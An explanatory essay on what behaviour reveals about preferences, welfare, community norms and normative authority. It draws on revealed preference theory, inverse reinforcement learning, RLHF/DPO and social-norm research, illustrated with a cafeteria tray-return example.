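# What behaviour shows about community norms, individual preferences and normative authority

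## What can be learned from watching what people do?

Economists, sociologists and the builders of machine-learning systems all draw conclusions from records of what people do. The records may be purchases, clicks, or online posts that moderators left in place, and people use them to answer questions of quite different kinds. A small case shows the differences. A stranger walks into a cafeteria in a foreign country. She sees a rack for used trays at the far end of the room, and no sign telling anyone to use it. Over lunch most of the diners get up, cross the room and return their trays. A few leave theirs on the table. She might want to know three things:

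1. Is returning one's tray the accepted thing to do here?
2. Does each diner want to return the tray, or gain anything by it?
3. Should anyone return a tray, the stranger included?

A visitor who watches diners return their trays over a lunch hour has decent initial evidence of the local custom. She learns much less about the diners' own attitudes, because they may have enjoyed the walk, wanted to avoid a scene, or acted out of habit. She learns almost nothing about whether anyone should return a tray unless she adds a view of her own, such as that visitors ought to follow local custom or that it is unfair to leave a mess for the staff.

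Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, use a scene much like this one to introduce the problem of how people work out unwritten rules. One diner returns a tray, another walks out without doing so, and a bystander loudly scolds the one who left it. Someone who simply liked tidiness could return her own tray without minding what others did with theirs, so the scolding suggests that at least one person expects others to return their trays. It doesn't show how many people share that expectation, or whether the scolder was right. Tan and Ong assume that everybody in the room shares a norm, while a desire belongs to one person. An observer who watches another diner therefore learns more about the norm, but almost nothing about what the previous diner wanted.

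### The terms

The stranger's notes are *choice data*, which are records of what people did and, where she knows them, the options they had. The options matter, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) shows. Erna, a dinner guest, can take the last apple in the basket or go without dessert. She goes without out of politeness, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. An observer who wrote down only "no apple" might conclude that Erna doesn't care for apples. Similarly, what an observer can infer from a tray on a cafeteria table depends on whether the rack had room.

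A *preference*, in the encyclopedia's sense, is someone's evaluation of one thing as against another, such as a diner preferring to return a tray rather than leave it. A *revealed preference* is a ranking of options that an observer attributes to a person based on that person's choices. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) describes how this works. An observer sees someone choose x and reject y, says the person has revealed a preference for x, and then defines the person's *utility* as a number for each option, higher for the options the person prefers. If a diner prefers returning the tray, the numbers could be 2 for returning and 1 for leaving, or 50 and 3, because they record only the order. They don't measure pleasure or selfishness. Sen points out that, on these definitions, an egoist and an altruist both maximise their own utility, as long as each chooses consistently.

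The axioms of revealed preference are formal conditions that a set of choices must meet to count as consistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, later argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Erna's choices, for example, look inconsistent until one knows about her manners.

*Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the candidates into material conditions such as food and shelter, the satisfaction of wishes, and states of mind such as happiness. Suppose a diner with a bad knee crosses the room because she doesn't want to burden the staff. She satisfies her wish, but her knee is sore afterward. Whether the walk was good for her depends partly on which of these views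 is right, and observing more walks can't settle that question.

A *community regularity* is a stable pattern in what members of a community do, tolerate or reward in a given kind of situation. Here it might be that regulars return their trays after lunch and give disapproving looks to people who don't. Even to identify this pattern, the stranger has to decide who counts as a member (do the tourists by the door?), which occasions belong together, and whether one lunch hour is enough to call the pattern stable. She also has to distinguish what most people do from what most people approve of, because these are different kinds of norm and can differ.

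*Normative authority* is the standing of a rule or practice to give people real reasons to comply, beyond the fact that it exists. Suppose the stranger had instead seen most diners refuse to sit beside foreign workers. She would have the same kind of evidence, perhaps just as lopsided, but few people would conclude that she ought to join in. There probably is a reason to return trays, since somebody has to clear the tables. The practice can strengthen that reason. If the owner has cut the staff because diners clear up after themselves, an abandoned tray now makes more work for someone than it used to. But the reason is still the extra work, and the count of returned trays establishes it only when combined with a premise about what diners owe to the people who clean up.

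That leaves *identification*, a term from statistics and econometrics. Data of a given kind identify an unknown quantity if an unlimited supply of them, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. Suppose 90 in every 100 diners return their trays. If the stranger comes back every day for ten years and the habit holds, her estimate of that share will keep improving. Now suppose two cafeterias have the same share. In one, the 90 like a tidy room. In the other, they would rather go straight back to work, and return their trays only for fear of a scolding. If she records only who returned a tray, her notes from the two cafeterias will look the same, and ten more years of such notes won't tell her which is which. She needs a different kind of data, such as what diners do when they believe nobody is looking, or an assumption, such as that people only do what they enjoy. The assumption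 would settle the matter at once, but her answer would then come from the assumption rather than from her notes.

### How one word came to cover several questions

People often mix up these distinct questions. Much of the confusion comes from the word "preference", which can mean a choice, the motive behind it, a judgement of what is better, or what is good for the person.

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates several of these uses. A waiter who asks Jill whether she would prefer the soup or the salad only wants to know which she chooses. Someone who says that a dog prefers ground beef to dry food is talking about enjoyment. When Margaret Thatcher expressed a preference for one policy over another, she was judging which was superior. An employer who gives preference to some group of applicants is favouring them, which implies neither liking nor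 a judgement of merit. Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total comparative evaluations, meaning judgements that take in everything the person considers relevant. That is sensible, but it creates a problem for the stranger. A diner's total evaluation may already include her regard for the local custom, along with sympathy for the staff and dislike of the walk. The norm then helps form her preference, so an observer who has established that she prefers to return her tray still hasn't learned what she would want if the custom were different.

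Motive is a further complication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some economists treat preferences as nothing more than patterns in choice, while their opponents treat them as states of mind. "She prefers to return the tray" summarises what she did on the first view and can explain it on the second. It can't do both at once, because a preference that consists in her returning the tray doesn't explain why she returned it. Sen criticised economic theory in general for this circularity, since economists explained behaviour by preferences and then defined preferences by behaviour.

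Earlier economists largely took people to be pursuing pleasure, and utility measured how much of it they got. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough, and that social scientists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists never fully adopted his approach, according to the encyclopedia, but the word "utility" stayed in use throughout and kept some of its old associations, so someone who hears that an outcome has high utility for a person naturally assumes that it is good for that person.

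*Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, says that neoclassical economics assumes people have stable preferences that don't vary with context, and judges outcomes by how well they satisfy those preferences. So a ranking that began as a description of choices can end up as a measure of how well a policy serves people. Sen objected that economists expected a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what should be done, and actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked, in a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces.

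The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that preference cannot be tied tightly to both choice and welfare. This is probably right, because people choose partly out of concern for others, or from commitment to justice, tradition or convention. Fanciullo goes further in *On Sense and Preference*, arguing that the word has two senses, one closely connected only with choice and the other only with welfare, and that welfare economics is in deadlock because economists have missed this. None of this is an objection to using "preference" purely as shorthand for a pattern of choice. The shorthand is often good enough for predicting how many trays diners will return tomorrow, but it is a mistake to take the prediction as proof that they are better off or that they approve.

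### Comparisons and clicks

Machine learning inherited the problem when developers began to train systems on human reactions. Recommender systems learn from clicks and from how long people linger on an item, which are choice data that nobody had to ask for. With language models, developers usually do ask. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the standard form that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe, annotators compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. Developers then train a *reward model*, a program that gives each response a score, to predict those answers, and finally they tune the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does without the separate reward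 model. It relies on a piece of algebra that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. Suppose that training maximises a reward *r* but carries a penalty for straying from the original model. Then the reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is recoverable from the best model that such training could reach:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

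Here π\* is the probability that the best model gives to the response, π_ref is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The term with *Z* depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline. The procedure requires only pairs with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and the calculation is the same wherever the marks came from.

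What a trained model represents depends on how its developers interpret the annotators' answers. Ghafouri and colleagues list three assumptions developers make when they treat those answers as human preferences: that each annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the truth where annotators disagree. These are identifying assumptions, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not show whether they hold. Pooling also raises the question of whose answers are included. If the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, the resulting system follows an implicit rule for combining their answers, and the result should not be treated as society's preferences.

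### A narrower target

One response is to aim for something more modest than inferring individual preferences. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) train language models on what an online community has accepted, using traces such as upvotes and replies instead of asking annotators for comparisons. They aim to recover community-level regularities and expressly disclaim any attempt to infer individual utilities. They also warn against treating acceptance as endorsement or consent, because power, platform design and moderation shape it, and because it reflects the people most able or willing to take part.

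The general claim is that inferring a community's regularities takes fewer assumptions beyond the data than inferring individual utilities, but can be used to answer fewer questions, and that neither regularities nor utilities carry normative authority by themselves. To report that nine in ten regulars at a cafeteria return their trays, a stranger needs a fair sample and a decision about who the regulars are. To rank the options for each diner, she also needs some account of why that diner did or didn't return the tray.

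The claim could fail in two ways. First, calling behaviour "accepted" says more than calling it "frequent", and an observer working out what a community tolerates or rewards may still rely on assumptions about what its members think. Second, people may use the description to direct behaviour. A stranger who notes that most diners return their trays has only described what they do. If the owner trains a robot on the stranger's notes and sets it to tell newcomers to return theirs, the pattern has become an instruction, and someone should be able to explain why newcomers should follow it.

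Gerard and Volkova's vocabulary shows how hard it is to make only modest claims from behaviour. They call acceptance an implicit preference signal, and they assume that responses a community repeatedly accepts are more likely to match its preferences. Testing that assumption requires first deciding what it means for a community, as distinct from its members, to prefer one response to another.

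## What do one person's choices reveal about that person's preferences and welfare?

An observer who wants to know whether a cafeteria does a diner any good has to infer from the diner's choices how the diner ranks the options, and then infer from that ranking what is good for the diner. Economists have put most of their effort into the first step. They began with shopping, because a record of prices and purchases lets them work out what else a shopper could have bought with the same money.

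### Consistent shoppers

Samuelson's 1938 proposal rested on a condition that economists now call the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods, *x*, when she could have afforded a different basket, *y*. Then she should buy *y* only when *x* is beyond her budget. Write *p_x* and *p_y* for the prices on the two occasions, and *p · x* for the cost of basket *x* at prices *p*. The condition is:

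$$p_x \cdot y \le p_x \cdot x \ \text{ and } \ y \ne x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_y \cdot x > p_y \cdot y$$

A person's purchases can easily fail to fit any fixed ranking of baskets. Suppose coffee costs 2 and cake costs 1, and a woman buys four coffees and one cake for 9. One coffee and four cakes would have cost her 6. The next week the prices swap, and she buys one coffee and four cakes for 9, although last week's basket would have cost only 6. If she always prefers more of both goods to less, no fixed ranking can produce both purchases. She might have a good reason, such as a visitor who likes cake, but then her ranking changed between the two weeks.

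Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces what happened next. Samuelson wanted to remove utility from economics and to derive the theory of demand from conditions on observable choice alone. The weak axiom gave him only part of that theory. It compares purchases two at a time, so a longer loop can slip through. Here is one with three goods:

| Week | Prices of coffee, cake, fruit | Quantities bought | Cost of week 1's basket | Cost of week 2's basket | Cost of week 3's basket |
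|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 1, 4 | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 4, 4, 1 | 21 | 18 | 15 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 4, 4 | 15 | 21 | 18 |

Any two of these weeks are consistent with each other. In week 1, for example, the shopper could have afforded week 2's basket, but in week 2 she couldn't have afforded week 1's. Yet over the three weeks she has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a *strong axiom* that rules out such loops of any length. With it he could recover everything that the older theory of utility implied about demand, because if a shopper's demand satisfies the axiom, some utility function would produce exactly that demand. As Beck notes, a programme meant to abolish utility thus produced tools for constructing it.

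Sydney Afriat supplied the construction in 1967, and it works on a finite pile of receipts. For each purchase *i*, with basket *x_i* and prices *p_i*, the economist looks for a utility number *U_i* and a positive number *λ_i*, which is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper that day. The numbers have to satisfy, for every pair of purchases,

$$U_j \le U_i + \lambda_i \, p_i \cdot (x_j - x_i)$$

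The woman with the coffee and cake fails this test. In each week the other basket was 3 cheaper than the one she bought, so *U₂* must be at most *U₁* − 3*λ₁*, and *U₁* must be at most *U₂* − 3*λ₂*. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −3(*λ₁* + *λ₂*), which is impossible when both λs are positive. For a shopper who passes, the numbers exist, and economists can build a utility function from them and use it to predict what she would choose from menus she has not yet faced.

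Passing the test isn't always difficult. If prices stay the same and only a shopper's income changes, she can't fail, because the larger budget always contains everything in the smaller one. A pass also shows only that some ranking fits her purchases, not that she consulted one.

### The last apple

A guest at a party sees a fruit tray with one apple and two pears, and takes a pear. Had there been a second apple, he would have taken an apple. The example is Sen's, and the guest is following the same rule of manners as Erna, who wouldn't take the last apple in the basket. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, examine what such a guest does to the axioms. There are no prices on a fruit tray, so the weak axiom takes a simpler form: someone who chooses *x* from a menu that includes *y* should not, on another menu that includes both, choose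 *y* and reject *x*. Written out with each fruit labelled, the menus are:

- Tray 1: {apple 1, pear 1, pear 2}. He takes pear 1.
- Tray 2: {apple 1, apple 2, pear 1, pear 2}. He takes apple 1.

He chose apple 1 over pear 1 from one tray and pear 1 over apple 1 from the other. He also broke a weaker rule, Chernoff's condition, under which adding a fruit should never make him switch between two that were already there. But nobody who knows the rule of manners would call him confused.

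The natural way to remove the inconsistency is to include the whole tray in the description of each option, so that the guest chooses "apple 1 from a tray with one apple and two pears" or "apple 1 from a tray with two apples and two pears". But then no option appears on more than one menu, so no choice can contradict another. The guest could pick his fruit by rolling dice and still satisfy the axiom. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the axioms lose their interest under this description, because they are logically impossible to violate.

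They propose a less drastic change, recording only the features of the menu that matter to the rule, here whether the fruit is the last of its kind. On tray 1 the guest rejected "apple 1, the last apple", and on tray 2 he took "apple 1, not the last", so he hasn't reversed himself. His choices could still violate the axiom. If a third tray holds three apples and two pears and he takes pear 1, he has chosen "pear 1, not the last" over "apple 1, not the last", the opposite of his choice on tray 2, and manners can't explain the reversal. But an observer can identify the right features only if she already knows the rule and knows that this guest cares about it, and she can't learn either from the fruit he took.

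Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura propose another solution, in which the observer excludes the options the norm forbids and tests the guest's choices among the rest. This assumes that the guest always obeys the norm, but he may treat it as one consideration among several. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that a man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may well take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear.

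A menu can also change what people believe. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a restaurant customer offered steak or fish orders fish. When the waiter adds that there are also frog's legs and fried snails, the customer switches to steak. In his experience only good restaurants serve snails, and he trusts a good restaurant to cook steak well. Taken alone, his choices show the same reversal as the party guest's.

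A failed consistency test is evidence that the observer hasn't described the options as the chooser sees them, that the chooser is inconsistent among the options as he sees them, or both. The choices alone don't show which. Bhattacharyya and colleagues infer that an outside observer can never be certain that someone's choices are incoherent, because there is no limit to the concerns that person might have. She can say at most that the choices are incoherent if she has listed everything the person cares about.

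### Are preferences anything more than patterns?

An economist might reply that none of this matters, because she never claimed to know what was in the guest's head. Beck distinguishes three things called revealed preference theory. The first is a research programme, the mathematics developed from Samuelson to Afriat. The second is a claim about evidence, that economists should consider only choices. The third is a claim about what preferences are, that saying someone prefers coffee to tea means only that she would choose coffee in certain circumstances. Beck calls this third claim behaviourism. It applies only within economics, so an economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean what anyone else would mean. Beck thinks the mathematics is useful but both claims are wrong.

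The main argument against behaviourism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, takes an example from Francesco Guala in which Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences, so a preference can't simply be what a person does. An observer could work out each man's preferences if she knew his beliefs, or his beliefs if she knew his preferences, but she can't work out either from the restaurant visit alone.

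The other standard argument extends Sen's complaint of circularity to causation. If a preference consists in choosing something, it can't also have caused the choice.

A person can also have preferences that none of her own choices could reveal. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe a game in which two players each pick *a* or *b*. Both prefer matching on *a* to matching on *b*, and prefer either match to a mismatch. The first player's choices can show that she prefers matching to not matching, but they can't show that she prefers the *a* outcome to the *b* outcome, because moving from one to the other requires the second player to switch too. Two people stuck on *b* may therefore both prefer *a* without their choices showing it.

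Defenders of behaviourism take different positions. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists need to know about beliefs but includes those beliefs in the description of the options. On this account, Tony wasn't choosing between two pizzerias, because he thought only one was open. His preferences can still consist only in his choices. Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice, even though they walk through the same door, so behaviour doesn't show what either of them chose. Thoma also says that a description should include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change what the person chooses. Beck objects that an economist can't identify those features without knowing what the person cares about, which Thoma hoped to leave out.

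Beck's reply is a little too simple. An observer could in principle find out by experiment that "last of its kind" changes what the party guest takes, without ever asking why. But there are far too many features to test them all, so in practice she would need some idea of the guest's motives to know where to start.

Thoma also argues that the preferences in economists' models are too finely specified to be states of mind. In an example Beck reports, a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make her choices consistent, an economist must say that she prefers coffee to tea on a quiet day and tea to coffee on the day of an important meeting. Thoma doubts that people form such specific attitudes before they choose. Hausman answers that choices are no more finely specified than attitudes, since the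 woman only ever drinks coffee or tea. A circumstance the economist left out, such as a sore throat, could still lead her to make a choice the economist didn't expect.

Beck uses the same case to show what behaviourists give up by not treating preferences as real causes. If an economist watches the woman only on quiet days, "coffee above tea" describes her choices perfectly, but it is false as a claim about what produces them, because the mechanism also responds to meetings. Someone who believes preferences are real causes therefore makes a claim that could turn out to be wrong, and learns something if it holds up. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend a view of this kind, that preferences are as real as electrons, though nobody observes either directly.

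Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies to the objection about causes that the critics rely on a view of explanation that defenders of revealed preference should reject. On a unificationist view, a theory explains by bringing many separate facts under a few patterns, as a utility function does when it covers years of purchases. Beck considers a different defence, that one choice can cause another. Suppose a woman who chooses coffee over tea also chooses a coin-toss for coffee over a coin-toss for tea. If preferences are only choices, changing the first choice should change the second. But if someone jogs her hand so that she ends up with tea, she will still want the coin-toss for coffee. To change both choices, one would have to change whatever in her produces them, which is what most people mean by her preference.

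Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, makes a claim about what economists' models mean, not about ordinary preferences, so it seems to me wrong to dismiss the view as crude behaviourism.

Clarke argues that when an economist writes that Eve prefers lobster to steak, this is shorthand for a pattern in what Eve would choose, just as a blue line on a transport map can stand for a motorway without implying that motorways are blue lines. Economists who use this shorthand can still draw on evidence other than choices. Clarke imagines researchers who spend a year finding out how 20 people trade off Coke against Pepsi and notice that each person's skin response to a sip of Coke predicts the result. They could then improve a model of millions of consumers by measuring skin responses, even though the model is only about choices.

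Clarke's version is probably the most defensible, largely because he claims the least. He expressly sets aside the argument from belief and the problem of people who choose for the sake of others. An observer who adopts his shorthand no longer asks what the diner in the cafeteria wants, but she can predict what the diner will do, which may be all an economist studying a tax needs.

### Machines that infer goals

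Engineers who want a machine to work out what somebody is after run into the same trouble. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which scores situations, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high total. *Inverse reinforcement learning* goes the other way: the machine observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would account for it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions fit when the behaviour is the best possible. Call the action that the person takes in each situation *a₁*. A list of rewards *R*, one for each situation, fits the behaviour if, for every other action *a*,

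$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

Here *P* gives the chances of moving from each situation to each other one under a given action, *I* is the identity matrix, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The part ending in *R* is the total reward the person can expect from each situation onward. The condition is therefore that no other action would, on average, have put her in a better situation.

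Setting every reward to zero fits any behaviour, because if nothing matters to the person, nothing she does is a mistake. Ng and Russell therefore added tie-breakers, such as favouring rewards under which the observed action is much better than the next-best one. These give the machine an answer, but they are assumptions about people that the behaviour doesn't support.

People also make mistakes, and allowing for this makes their preferences even harder to infer from their choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns her goals into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and different pairs of reward function and planner can produce the same ones. For example, a diner who returns her tray every day may want tidy tables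 and act sensibly, want messy tables and always pick the worst available means, or want nothing and walk to the rack by reflex.

Rubinstein and Salant describe a character much like the second diner. He has a clear idea of what would make him happy, but a fault in his "operating system" makes him always do what makes him least happy. His choices are perfectly consistent, so an economist could fit a utility function to them, but Rubinstein and Salant say it would be absurd to treat that function as a sign of how well he is doing.

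Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such people, however far-fetched they seem. We can turn a short description of a sensible planner and its goals into the perverse pair by reversing the goals and having the planner aim for the lowest score, which adds almost nothing to the length. The reflex pair is even simpler in one respect, because it needs no goals. To rule out these pairs, an observer needs assumptions about how people reason or about which of their reactions show that they made a mistake.

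Regret is one such reaction. Beck borrows another of Guala's examples, in which two neighbours refuse to give money for a Christmas fair. One hates fairs, while the other thinks nobody else will pay and is sorry that the fair won't happen. His regret is good evidence that he would give if others did, but only if the observer assumes that regret has something to do with what people want.

More varied behaviour can also help. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that watching someone pursue the same goals in a second, sufficiently different environment can determine her rewards up to a constant. But they assume the observer already knows how she turns rewards into actions, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann dropped. Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward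 Learning*, accepted that several reward functions will often remain possible and asked which one to use. The best choice depends on the application and may be a function that doesn't fit the data. This is a sensible way to build a machine that has to act, but it doesn't establish what the person wants.

### From preference to welfare

Even if the observer has ranked the diner's preferences correctly, it doesn't follow that the diner is better off when she gets what she prefers. Hausman mentions Abigail, who wants the Republicans to win the Senate while rightly believing that a Democratic majority would be better for her. Her preference is consistent with her belief because people have preferences about elections, strangers and the distant future, and many of these have little to do with how their own lives go.

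In *Rational Fools*, Sen made a related distinction between sympathy and commitment. If a woman acts to stop someone being tortured because the thought of it makes her ill, she is acting from *sympathy*, and she feels better if she succeeds. If the thought doesn't make her feel any worse but she acts because she thinks torture is wrong, she is acting from *commitment*, and may knowingly leave herself worse off. An observer who sees only that she gave up her Saturday to campaign can't tell which motive she had, and so can't tell whether campaigning did her any good.

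Fear is another reason a person's choices may not reveal their welfare. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives the example of someone who joins a riot against the government. His choice shows that he would rather riot than not. It doesn't show that he wants a new government, because he may think it dangerous to be seen staying out of the riot.

Preferences can also shrink to fit what is available, and philosophers call such preferences *adaptive*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A woman whose family never let her study may say, sincerely, that she doesn't care for books, and turn down an evening class when one is offered. Her choices match her stated wishes, so a record of both would show a person getting what she wants. Sen worried that a measure of welfare based on satisfied desires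 would count people as well off because they had learned to expect very little.

Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* that a person's preferences can be evidence of her welfare but don't make it up. They are good evidence when she is choosing for her own benefit, knows the relevant facts and judges them well. A woman buying shoes for herself usually meets those conditions, since she can feel whether they pinch, but a woman choosing a pension may not. This seems the right way to use choice data, but it requires other evidence, because a list of purchases doesn't show which of them met the conditions.

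B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to do without such conditions. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) they proposed judging a person's welfare by her choices directly, while allowing that she may choose differently in different circumstances. They write *d* for circumstances that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which a cafeteria displays its food, and *C(X, d)* for what she would choose from menu *X* in those circumstances. Option *x* is then unambiguously better for her than *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available:

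$$x \, P^* \, y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \ \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ with } x,y \in X$$

Suppose a customer takes whichever of cake and fruit she comes to first, but never takes a stale roll when she could have either. By this criterion, cake and fruit are both better for her than the roll, and neither is better than the other. This accurately reflects her choices, but the more they vary, the fewer options the criterion can rank. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let economists discard choices that a person made under a misunderstanding. This restores some comparisons, but economists need evidence about how the person was thinking to decide which choices to discard.

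Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can also give a definite ranking that is wrong. Clarke describes a man, Adam, who sometimes buys kitchenware compulsively instead of renting films. He has no use for it, and it gives him no pleasure before or after he buys it. A model that exaggerates how much Adam likes kitchenware may predict his spending very well. If he gave in to the compulsion every time, the criterion, applied to all his choices with none excluded, would rank kitchenware above a film he would have enjoyed.

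Other behavioural economists go further and try to work out what a person would choose if she made no errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to this idea of a "purified" preference. They think it treats each of us as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. Even with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, the customer choosing between cake and fruit might still prefer whichever she sees first, so there may be no settled ranking for the economist to uncover.

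This is a good objection to purifying preferences in general, but it is weaker against correcting plain mistakes of fact. Beck repeats a case of Thoma's in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he takes it for avocado. We can see that Sam got something he didn't want without a theory of an inner rational agent.

### What Twitter users clicked on and what they wanted

Ranked feeds put these ideas into practice, because the companies that run them choose posts largely by predicting what each user will click on, like or share. A post's position in the feed can also affect those choices, which makes it harder to infer users' preferences from them. Rubinstein and Salant imagine an employer who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and chooses the top one. An observer concludes that she prefers candidate A, but she never opened the files and always takes the top one.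 They recommend recording the order in which people see their options, as well as the options themselves.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared engagement against what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected about ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had ranked highest and about ten of the latest tweets from accounts the user followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. The users then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

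Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the chronological feed, by about 0.06 of a standard deviation. But they rated the political tweets it chose about 0.18 of a standard deviation lower than the chronological ones. Of the algorithm's political tweets, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38 per cent. Users also reported that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents.

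These differences are modest and come from one platform in one month, and the small overall gain matters as much as the political loss. Engagement is of some use as a guide to what people want. It does worst on material that people react to strongly but would rather not have seen, as one would expect if people sometimes click because they are irritated.

Milli and her colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced anger and hostility but risked showing people fewer tweets from the other side. We can't tell from users' answers whether that would be good for them. A user may ask for fewer angry tweets because they spoil her evening, or because she would like to be the sort of person who doesn't read them. She may also be better off hearing from people she would rather avoid.

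## What does it mean for a community to accept something?

Returning a tray could be the accepted thing to do in a cafeteria where no diner actually wants to return one. Acceptance belongs to a group, and the word can refer to several different facts about it. People may call a practice accepted because:

- most members do it;
- members who notice it let it pass;
- members approve of it;
- members believe that they have to do it.

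A practice can be common and tolerated even though people neither approve of it nor think it a duty. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), describes a culture where people commonly bribe officials and others put up with it, although the law forbids bribes and many individuals strongly object to them. In an imaginary town like that, most people who apply for a building permit put some money in with the form. Their neighbours know and say nothing, though most of them think the practice is disgraceful and nobody believes that applicants owe the clerk a payment. People would generally approve of anyone who reported the clerk to the police, but hardly anyone does and nobody feels bound to. Everyone in the town also agrees that people must declare all their income for tax, yet most leave some out.

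Tolerance is particularly hard to infer from a record of what people did. If a man bribes an official for a permit and his neighbours keep quiet, they may not mind the bribe, or they may soon need permits of their own. An observer who notes only that nothing happened to him can't tell which.

### Expectations about other people

Many researchers use a simpler division, which they trace to 1990 work by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues. A *descriptive norm* is what most people in a group do, or what members believe most people do. An *injunctive norm* is what members approve or disapprove of, or what they believe others in the group approve or disapprove of. The economists Krupka and Weber note in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013) that both kinds affect behaviour.

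In the town with the corrupt clerk, bribery is the descriptive norm, but the injunctive norm is against it. Counting the envelopes with money in them would show what most applicants do, but not what anyone thinks of it. Whether people scold or thank each other for what they do would be better evidence of their opinions. The distinction between descriptive and injunctive norms does not, however, separate approval from obligation. The injunctive norm supports both reporting the clerk and declaring one's income, though people in the town think only declaring one's income is a duty.

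Bicchieri argues that neither a pattern of behaviour nor a set of opinions is enough for a social norm. Her account depends on what people expect of one another. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental methods*, a review of how economists measure norms, set out her conditions one at a time. For a diner and the rule "return your tray", they are:

1. The diner knows that the rule exists and that it applies after lunch in this cafeteria. Bicchieri calls this *contingency*.
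2. She believes that enough of the other diners return their trays. This is her *empirical expectation*.
3. She believes that enough of them expect her to return hers. This is her *normative expectation*. In a stronger version, she also believes that they want her to comply and may punish her if she doesn't.
4. She prefers to return her tray on condition that she has both of these expectations. This is her *conditional preference*.

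The rule is a social norm in the cafeteria if enough of the diners meet all the conditions. Of these, the conditional preference is the hardest to establish from a record of behaviour. Bicchieri says that she brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to brush theirs, but that she wouldn't ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Someone who watched her only while others behaved as usual would see her do what they did in both cases. To tell the habit from the norm, the observer would have to find out what she would do if her expectations of others changed.

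Bicchieri suggests asking people hypothetical questions. A man who always tells the truth may realise, when asked to imagine a world of liars, that he would start lying too. He need not have been conscious of this preference before. Such answers are weaker evidence than choices, but he may never face the choice that would settle the matter.

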